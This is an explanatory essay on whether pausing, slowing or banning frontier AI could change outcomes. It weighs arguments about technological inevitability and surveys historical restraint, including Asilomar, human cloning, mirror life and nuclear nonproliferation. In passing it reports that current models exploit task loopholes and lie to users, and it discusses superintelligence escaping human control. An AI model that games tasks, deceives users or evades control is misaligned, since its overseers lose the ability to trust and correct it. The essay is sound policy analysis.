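# Whether slowing or pausing advanced AI development can change its outcomes

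## What does it mean to slow or pause AI, and why do some think it would change nothing?

Slowing or pausing AI means deliberately holding back development at the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them. This could happen through law, agreement between states or companies, or one developer's own restraint. Supporters mostly worry about systems that do not exist yet. Advanced AI would match or exceed the best human experts at most intellectual work, and superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Such systems might permanently escape human control and, in the worst case, drive humanity extinct. Since 2023, proposals for a slowdown have moved from open letters into draft legislation.

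One objection to all such proposals accepts that advanced AI is dangerous, and would apply even if a slowdown were affordable and enforceable. It holds that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone decides, and that humans will then have as little say over their future as gorillas now have over theirs, so a few more years or a little more preparation cannot change the outcome. Judging this argument requires knowing what people propose to slow and how fast it is advancing.

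### Pauses, slowdowns and bans

A pause stops work on making frontier systems more capable, either for a set time or until conditions are met. People may keep using existing systems. A slowdown, or pacing, lets progress continue at a deliberately lower rate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

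A ban prohibits everyone from building a particular technology, either until certain conditions are met or permanently. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) and strong public support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned that demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and they think the wait could last decades. The blog essay *On Inevitability* (2026) comes close to proposing a permanent ban. It gives no conditions that would make superintelligence acceptable, because it argues that a world in which humans are economically useless will eventually have no humans.

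In practice these categories overlap. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so Scher and colleagues set their training limit low, at a scale that some near-frontier models of 2025 had already passed. Their ban on superintelligence would in effect be a long pause on most frontier progress.

Proposed pauses differ in length and geographic reach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short pause inside the United States, which could take advantage of the concentration of frontier development there, from a long moratorium, which would need worldwide enforcement. During the moratorium, work such as applying narrow AI to biology and medicine would continue, and more activities would be permitted as understanding improved. The moratorium could end once humanity had justified confidence that further development would not cause catastrophe.

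### What a slowdown would act on

Developers make frontier AI out of compute (chips, data centres and electricity), algorithms, data and the work of skilled people. The product is a model, which consists mostly of weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. An automated process sets the weights, rather than engineers writing them by hand. It runs the model on vast amounts of text, code and other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is called reinforcement learning. The algorithms are the methods used throughout this process, and better ones get more capability out of the same chips.

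For that reason a cap on chips alone would slow progress without stopping it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures against several of the ingredients: strict limits on training compute, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, and a ban on particular lines of algorithmic research, backed by monitoring of the researchers' computers. The limits on chips look more practical than the ban on research, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that inspectors can count, while a researcher can keep an idea for a better algorithm in their head. But few people are involved in this research. *On Inevitability* counts only two companies at the frontier, both in one city, and says the people able to advance it are so few that they keep moving between firms.

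These systems are also hard to control because of how developers make them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues point out that developers cannot write a goal directly into a model's weights. They can only reward behaviour they like and inspect the results, and a system that behaves well in training may not do so in unfamiliar circumstances. As evidence that the problem remains unsolved, Scher and colleagues note that models still exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite the best efforts of the companies that train them. They conclude that developers are not on track to solve alignment before superintelligence. Amodei, who runs an AI company and has access to its models, is more hopeful, and calls current systems an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong.

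Time matters because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three steps. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable AI. Progress accelerates if a gain in capability leads to a larger gain the next time around the loop, and the effect dies away if the next gain is smaller. The second step looks like the weak one, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, which use compute, and a million AI researchers waiting for the same chips would not achieve much.

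METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the closest outside look at how far this loop already runs, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson takes the result as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, and as weaker evidence of runaway progress. He thinks a doubling without a compute bottleneck rules out the most sceptical views, but that the bottleneck could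 still slow progress later, and he calls an explosion "far from inevitable".

Once AI systems do AI research, a company can add skilled labour by buying chips. Compute then becomes the most important input for a slowdown to control, because controlling it also controls much of the research.

### How fast things move now

METR's best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long human testers take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was roughly an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

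A doubling time of 3.6 months compounds to about a tenfold increase in a year. At that rate, a six-month pause would forgo slightly more than a threefold increase, as would a year-long slowdown to a doubling time of 7.2 months.

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimated task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Real work is also messier than test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task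 lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

Models' judgment lags as well. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had still improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. The 3.6-month figure therefore describes work that a computer can check, and is a poor guide to when AI will run a research programme unaided, the date that matters most for a slowdown.

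### The argument that delay changes nothing

The worry behind the argument is much older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper about the rapid improvement of machines, the English writer Samuel Butler called their eventual supremacy "simply a question of time". He expected humans to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in 1951, when he said that thinking machines, once begun, would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. His definition, reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, describes an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing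 machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement.

Joined to a belief that nobody can stop the process, the worry becomes an argument:

1. Advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides.
2. Once it exists, the less capable party no longer decides its own future.
3. So delay and preparation cannot change how things end.

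The claim that advanced AI is coming regardless is common, often among people who are not pessimistic about AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of two essays by AI company leaders, finds that both present advanced AI as the next stage in a long human story rather than as the result of recent investment decisions. Such stories also appear in policy debates. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 at which most witnesses came from the technology industry, and found that their accounts of AI cast alternative ways of governing it as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

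Each numbered claim can be true or false regardless of the others. Advanced AI might be unavoidable but remain a tool that people control. It might also be as dangerous as the fatalist fears but still avoidable, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues believe and why they drafted a treaty. Someone can also accept the first two claims and reject the conclusion.

If advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides, it follows only that it will arrive at some date. The conclusion that slowing or pausing would change nothing requires the chance of an acceptable outcome to be the same for every date and manner of arrival that people could bring about, where manner covers who builds the AI, how well they understand it and what safeguards surround it. That is a far stronger claim, and inevitability doesn't support it. *On Inevitability* points out by comparison that everyone dies eventually,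 yet nobody infers that they might as well die today.

Loss of control also does not prove that slowing or pausing would change nothing. The machines would make the later decisions, but those decisions could still vary. Butler's own comparison shows this, since a horse has no say in its future but fares very differently under different owners. (Butler expected the machines to be kind, because they would need people to feed and repair them.) If the builders of an advanced system can influence what it aims at, what they know and how much time they have may matter a great deal, even though they lose the power to correct it later.

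Neither Butler nor Good was a fatalist. Butler ends his letter by demanding the destruction of every machine, and he treats the reply that this is impossible as proof that human servitude has already begun. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good as saying that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop that condition. Good also wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. If he was right, delay would be harmful, and the fatalist would still be wrong to say that it changes nothing.

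A fatalist can repair the argument by adding a premise. One option is that nobody can align a superintelligence, so p(t, m) is close to zero for every t and m. Another is that competition determines how superintelligence arrives, so nobody really gets to choose m. Each premise needs its own evidence. Even if the first is true, a delay would still give people more years before the catastrophe, and they would value those years.

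An intervention might change whether advanced AI arrives, when it arrives, or what happens when it does. A permanent ban aims to prevent its arrival. A pause or slowdown delays it, usually in the hope that the extra time will improve the result. Amodei, for example, thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that the timing matters, because the same pause would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had.

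Adding a date also makes a claim of inevitability testable. Almost anything happens given unlimited time, so *On Inevitability* suggests saying "n-inevitable", meaning inevitable within n years, and then defending the choice of n. Good did commit to a date, as he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

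## Is advanced AI bound to be built sooner or later?

People who argue that delay changes nothing assume that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that human choices cannot substantially alter the course of technological development. Scholars mostly use the term to criticise one another, but some people in the AI industry openly defend the view.

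### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but never keep from reaching the valley floor. They argue that people will invent much the same things in much the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They founded Mechanize, a company that works towards automating the whole economy.

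Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, so inventions can be drawn as a branching diagram called a tech tree, an idea made popular by the computer game Civilization. Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that people discover this tree rather than design it.

One argument that advanced AI is bound to be built is that separate inventors often arrive at the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same method of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The technology writer Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* lists many more cases, including four inventors of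 photography and three of logarithms. The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that it was discoveries made only once that needed explaining.

Isolated societies also converge on similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

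Barnett and colleagues argue that economic incentives favour full automation. A person has to be present to use a vacuum cleaner, while a factory can make a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect the same in virtually every job, so that countries and firms that only assist their workers will lose to those that replace them. They accept that societies have restrained some technologies, but attribute this to good substitutes, as with nuclear power, or to slow rewards, as with human cloning. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

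Mechanize sells what its founders call unavoidable, and their essay ends with a job advertisement inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". This is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute it. More importantly, the founders concede that delaying or regulating a powerful technology may be possible, and that only forgoing it entirely seems beyond human ability. Their argument therefore leaves open when advanced AI will be built.

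Their wish to accelerate AI depends on that concession. When the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit attacked the essay in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Barnett replied that faster AI development would bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. That is a reason to hurry only if extra effort can make AI arrive sooner, in which case withholding effort can delay it.

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, had already proposed a more careful claim, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It states that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", then humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He argued that neglect won't prevent a technology forever, because even if funders ignore it, related instruments and understanding will improve until a tiny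 effort is enough to develop it. A ban on training large models would face this problem if it allowed chips and algorithms to keep improving.

The conjecture gives no date, and Bostrom describes two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited effort. Or people might never develop something they could have developed, even though research continued elsewhere. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second case, so the conjecture amounts to a prediction that such bans fail. It includes no evidence for that prediction beyond the argument from neglect. Bostrom adds that the results of completing the tree may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the surrounding laws and cultures, and that having a capability does not mean using it.

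In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued on more practical grounds that superintelligence would be hard to stop. They wrote that its benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of builders is rising quickly. Stopping it would therefore take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

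Yet the same statement suggests that the world could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would audit the largest projects, and tracking compute and energy use would help it find them. OpenAI's leaders thus treated a slowdown as workable and a stop as nearly impossible, although both need much of the same monitoring, and inspectors who can hold growth to a fixed yearly rate could in principle hold it to zero. A stop is harder mainly because it would have to last much longer, while cheaper chips would let more people build the forbidden system each year.

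### Inevitable by when?

The word "inevitable" makes it easy to move from a plausible claim about the distant future to a doubtful one about the present. Humans may well not be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, but it doesn't follow that anyone should build superintelligence today. In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti therefore wants people who make the claim to specify a number of years.

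Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance p that somebody builds superintelligence, if nobody has already. The chance that it exists after n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty for any p above zero. If p is 20%, the chance after ten years is 89%. If p is 1%, the chance after ten years is under 10%, and it takes 69 years to reach 50%. Superintelligence will almost certainly be built eventually in both cases, but a policy that lowered p from 20% to 1% would give most people now alive a very different future.

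Superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually only if p also does not fall too quickly. If p started at 10% and halved every year, perhaps because a ban became steadily more entrenched, superintelligence would have only about a 19% chance of ever arriving. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's conjecture must think p will not fall like this while research continues.

Borretti also denies that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years. He argues that a lone genius with a laptop cannot build it, that the two companies he counts at the frontier have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly, and that only the United States and China are in the race. In his view, it would have been much easier to argue that nuclear proliferation was unstoppable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted nuclear weapons and even North Korea managed to build them. His claim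 that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation is harder to accept, because witnesses from the technology industry dominated the Senate hearings that Leach studied.

His view that the field is concentrated seems to contradict OpenAI's leaders, who saw lower costs and more builders every year. Both can be right, because advancing the frontier can get more expensive while matching what others have already achieved gets cheaper. Suppose a system costs $100 billion to build today and the cost of building its equal falls threefold each year. In a little over four years it would cost less than $1 billion, which far more organisations could afford. Concentration therefore makes a halt easier to start than to maintain. How long a halt could last would depend on whether it also slowed the improvements in chips and algorithms that make imitation cheaper.

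### What independent discovery proves

Cases of simultaneous invention show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up in 1876, Gray would have supplied the telephone. This suggests that one AI company could not prevent superintelligence by declining to build it.

Cases where people independently made the same invention, as Hall and Héroult did with their aluminium process, are better evidence about what happens when one team stops than about what happens when every team does. If ten teams each have an independent 30% chance of making an invention within a given period, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one team drops out, that chance only falls to 96%. But if an enforced agreement cuts every team's chance to 1%, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to about 10%. The historical cases cannot show whether such an agreement would work, because nobody was trying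 to stop those inventors.

Lists of multiple discoveries also necessarily leave out anything that nobody discovered. And they mix inventions with discoveries of things that already existed. Kelly's list includes Neptune, whose existence two people predicted independently in 1846, but the planet would have been there if neither had. Barnett and colleagues could fairly answer that the possibility of a telephone was also there to find. But a technology has to be built before anyone can use it, and a superintelligence would likewise have to be built before it could take control of anything.

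Barnett and colleagues' own example from AI suggests a way to cause delay. Using the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough compute to train OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues take the short gap as a sign that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites. If so, anyone who can hold back a prerequisite can delay the invention, and large quantities of specialised chips are a prerequisite that governments can see and count.

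The evidence from isolated societies is more mixed than the essay suggests. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, though handcarts would have saved labour even without draught animals. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto their backs instead of having them pull carts. Greek craftsmen built an astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made a machine of similar complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. *No True Scotland* adds Cahokia, a powerful and complex North American society without writing, and argues against dismissing such cases because they are premodern or obscure. It concedes that recent societies may have more to teach about the present.

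A determinist can reply that carts did reach Mexico eventually. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any technology that a society lacks then counts as one that hasn't arrived yet. He has a similar complaint about the idea that only technologies with a decisive advantage are unstoppable, because the test of whether an advantage was decisive is whether people developed the technology. Naming a date would answer part of this complaint, since a prediction that somebody will build superintelligence by 2036 can turn out to be wrong.

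In *Human agency at stake*, the pseudonymous senyakk agrees with Mechanize about where history is heading. On this view, a better technology eventually wins, though accidents of history determine how long that takes. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but navies did not use such vessels in combat for almost two centuries because the supporting science and industry did not exist. Senyakk still leaves people to decide where and how fast to deploy a technology, and for whose benefit. The submarine was not delayed by restraint, but it shows that an "inevitable" development can take far longer to arrive than the delay that supporters of a pause are asking for.

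Drago accepts that inventions have prerequisites, but argues that people at a given level of technology can still choose what to build next. Nothing about computing requires tools for cyberattack to come before tools for defence. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years while it cost more than fossil fuels, and it now competes on price. He sees modern AI as the product of choices that made little commercial sense at the time. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors who expected no return funded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

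These examples are good evidence that people can make a technology arrive sooner and influence its form. They are weaker evidence that people can hold back a technology that others badly want, because it is easier to offer an alternative than to stop people from pursuing what they want. Drago also has a commercial interest in this argument, because his company, Workshop Labs, builds the kind of AI he recommends, which works on behalf of individual users.

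### How competition imitates fate

Scholars have disagreed about how much people control the course of technology. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his thesis on technological determinism and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed this debate in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. From the 1960s to the 1980s, scholars such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul wrote about technology almost as an independent force. A later generation studied particular inventions, such as the bicycle, and found only people with competing ideas, who might have settled on a quite different design. Dafoe thinks this generation was right about the details but dismissed the large patterns too quickly. One such pattern is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which let people predict improvements in chips years in advance.

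Dafoe argues that competition can push groups to adopt a new technology even if none of them wants the overall result. Any group may decline to adopt it, but if one group does and gains a military or economic advantage, the others come under pressure to follow, and those that refuse lose resources to that group. Dafoe notes that the move to farming probably made the median person's health and welfare worse for a very long time.

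Dafoe's account can also explain Drago's exceptions. An isolated society can go without a useful technology for centuries because no neighbour punishes it for doing so. Frontier AI companies are not isolated, so one that abstains alone can expect its competitors to take its customers and staff.

Competition makes advanced AI bound to be built only if someone else can adopt the technology, the advantage comes soon enough to matter, and competitors cannot hold one another to limits. An agreement is meant to change the last condition. If superintelligence would escape its builder's control, building it first brings no lasting advantage, although a government that doubts the danger may still race for it.

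The possibility of binding agreements is central to Kulveit's objection. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but he sees a trend towards acting more deliberately at large scales, and he argues that a civilisation that did so could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. One commenter replied that such a change would take 100 or 500 years, while the problem will arrive in 10 to 50. That is a strong reply if slowing AI requires a transformed civilisation. An agreement among two governments and a handful of companies would be a far smaller change, though still a difficult one.

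### Can belief in inevitability make itself true?

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence: it would lead to a much better world, and stopping it would be difficult and risky. Its stated reasons therefore included a belief that others would build the technology anyway. According to Borretti, similar beliefs lead executives to conclude that they must get there first and security officials to conclude that they must beat China. He also finds that safety researchers who think superintelligence is coming look for ways to make it go well, often without ever considering trying to prevent it.

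Drago thinks the belief also works as a recruiting tool. Few people can advance the frontier, and he says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to add a reported half a billion more before the researcher accepted. A company that needs such people gains a great deal by persuading them that refusing is pointless. Drago compares this with Karl Marx, who described revolution as a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring one about. The comparison is a little unfair, because a person can think something is certain and still want it sooner, as Barnett does.

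Belief in technological determinism may affect citizens as well as engineers. Taylor Dotson (2015) treats it as an obstacle to democratic control of technology, since people are unlikely to demand a say in something they think is unavoidable. Dafoe acknowledges this worry but warns against the opposite mistake of underestimating structural pressures, which leads people to spend their effort on changes that those pressures will cancel out.

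The belief that a race is inevitable can decide whether one happens, depending on what the competitors want. Suppose two developers would each most like both to stop. Each scores that outcome 3, building while the other stops 2, both building 1, and stopping while the other builds 0. A developer who thinks the other will stop with probability q expects 3q from stopping and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from building, so stopping is better if q is above one half. If both consider a race inevitable, q is low and both build, whereas both stop if they expect restraint, so either belief comes true when both developers hold it.

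This effect disappears if the score for building while the other stops is changed to 4. Building is then better for every value of q, so the developers will not stop however much they trust each other. They would need penalties that make building less attractive. Believing that advanced AI is inevitable therefore does the most harm when each developer would gladly stop if it trusted the other to stop too. This belief probably explains only part of the current race, since large profits and hopes of curing disease would attract developers anyway.

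### The version that survives

The evidence indicates that if AI research and chip production continue, and nothing binds all the leading developers, somebody will probably build advanced AI, and no single developer can prevent this by dropping out. At the current pace of progress, it may take only a few years. But this forecast assumes that people fail to act together, so it does not prove that acting together would fail.

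Fatalism requires the stronger claim that no decision could change when or how advanced AI arrives. Independent discovery does not support that claim. The founders of Mechanize allow that delay may be possible, and the leaders of OpenAI proposed a limit on the rate of progress, so neither group claimed this either. How advanced AI arrives matters even if its arrival is certain. A commenter on Kulveit's post observed that a driver can stop a car going 60 miles per hour with the brakes or by hitting a wall.

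The conditional claim is a more serious problem for a permanent ban than for a pause. A ban has to hold indefinitely while advanced AI gets easier to build, and a single failure may end it, whereas a pause has to hold only until it has served its purpose. If the chance of a breakdown were 2% a year, a five-year pause would have a 90% chance of lasting its full term, while a ban would have a 13% chance of lasting a century.

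## Have societies held back valuable technologies before?

Past attempts to hold back a technology give some idea of whether all the leading AI developers could keep to a pause.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that societies hold back technologies all the time. At the time, many people who feared extinction from AI would not consider slowing it down, and some of them assumed that restraining a technology would be radical and unheard-of. Grace lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that people have slowed or shelved over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Another example is strep A vaccines. By Grace's account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000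 people a year worldwide.

She also thinks the economic pressure behind new technologies is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin was neglected rather than deliberately held back, but the delay still counts against the idea that a valuable invention is developed as soon as it becomes possible.

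Societies can sometimes hold back a technology without a treaty. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it. If advanced AI would probably kill whoever built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop most people from trying. That information would stop only developers who believe the danger is real, and many expect to build advanced AI safely. But Grace notes that stigma and imitation also coordinate behaviour, and that countries with different cultures have often adopted similar rules for risky research.

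Grace suspects that people who worry about AI tend to treat any pressure, however small, as unlimited, and to count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay.

### Counting what nobody built

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected many more cases in his Verfassungsblog essay *Paths Untaken* (2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

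Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back technologies. People remember terrible new weapons but rarely hear about shelved proposals, some of which left no public record. When they do hear about a shelved project, they tend to assume that it was unworkable and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas finds that this is sometimes true, but that in a few cases officials seem to have held back because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure.

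Maas has since gathered about 160 possible cases of restraint, and says that many need much more investigation. Some may not be cases of restraint. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

A bigger problem is that researchers put cases on these lists because somebody held back. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, for example, collects technologies that someone had a strong incentive to pursue and did not, and AI Impacts has investigated only three of them. One solid case is enough to refute the claim that societies never forgo anything valuable, but no list of this kind can show how often restraint works. Nobody has counted how many technologies were as tempting as the 160 on Maas's list. If there were 200 in total, societies held back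 80% of them, but if there were 16,000, they held back 1%. Secrecy also distorts the record, because the most successful cheating is never discovered.

### Restraint among scientists

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance and escape the laboratory. On 26 July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess them. According to *Trust in Science*, the request covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and combining DNA from animal viruses with DNA that copies itself.

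The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Most participants agreed to resume the research under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The rules matched precautions to the danger of each experiment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and protective clothing. As the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains, the NIH paid for the vast majority of this research, so it could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

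Berg and Singer, two of the conference's organisers, recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, though many objected to it. They also reported that millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health, and that regulators had relaxed the rules as this became clear. The moratorium was a fairly easy test of scientists' restraint because it lasted only seven months, covered a small part of the field and had a conference planned to review it. It did not show whether scientists would have kept waiting if the danger had turned out to be real.

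The episode does show that a pause need not ruin a field. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) found that the local rules that followed around Boston enabled the commercial biotechnology industry rather than hindering research. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments banned cloning people, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person has been born. Scientists also agreed not to make gene edits to human embryos that the resulting children could pass on, at least until they knew much more about the risks. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes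 he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

The norm did not prevent the first violation, and most outsiders learned of it only afterwards. But China punished He Jiankui instead of treating his work as a national advantage. Grace finds it notable that countries have passed up these technologies without any explicit agreement, even though using them might make a country more competitive. Barnett and colleagues point to the slow payoff, which is a good reason to give this case less weight. Even a remarkable child takes about twenty years to grow up, while an AI company can sell a new model as soon as it finishes testing.

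The newest case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has created. Many of life's molecules could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. It would have no natural predators, and human immune systems might not work against it. In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 of them according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned against creating one. Their position, as summarised in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, is that nobody should make mirror life unless new data dispel the concerns. The report says that making it could be possible within 10 to 30 years.

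The campaign against mirror life is the closest precedent for banning superintelligence before anyone has built it, but it is too recent to count as a success. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some of the scientists who might eventually have built mirror organisms are now campaigning for a ban or heavy restrictions. The biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone" agrees that making mirror life is a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing it is still proving difficult. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines, so scientists have to decide where useful research should stop. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that it may now be possible to detect mirror life, but detecting an organism is different from finding a secret project before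 it succeeds.

### Restraint between states

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and most countries have since promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts about ten nuclear-armed countries, far fewer than could have built the weapons. Kennedy was arguing for arms control and had reason to stress the danger, so the gap between his warning and the outcome doesn't measure what the treaty achieved.

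The share of nuclear weapons programmes that countries abandoned is better evidence of restraint, because it does not depend on a forecast and it also counts the programmes that produced weapons. Maas reports that countries undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. If about ten produced nuclear weapons, around 70% did not. Some of those may never have got far, so this figure may overstate how often countries held back.

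Countries have given up nuclear weapons, or their efforts to build them, for different reasons. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, describes how Sweden pursued a bomb from the 1940s and could make one by the late 1950s. It dropped the programme in 1968, after its leaders decided that a small arsenal would deter little, might draw the country into a war and would take money from the welfare state. Public opinion had also turned against the bomb. Kazakhstan inherited a large Soviet arsenal in 1991 and considered keeping it for a time, but gave it up by 1995 with American money and technical help.

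However, the countries that wanted nuclear weapons most built them. The treaty did not stop the superpowers from adding to their stockpiles, and the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s.

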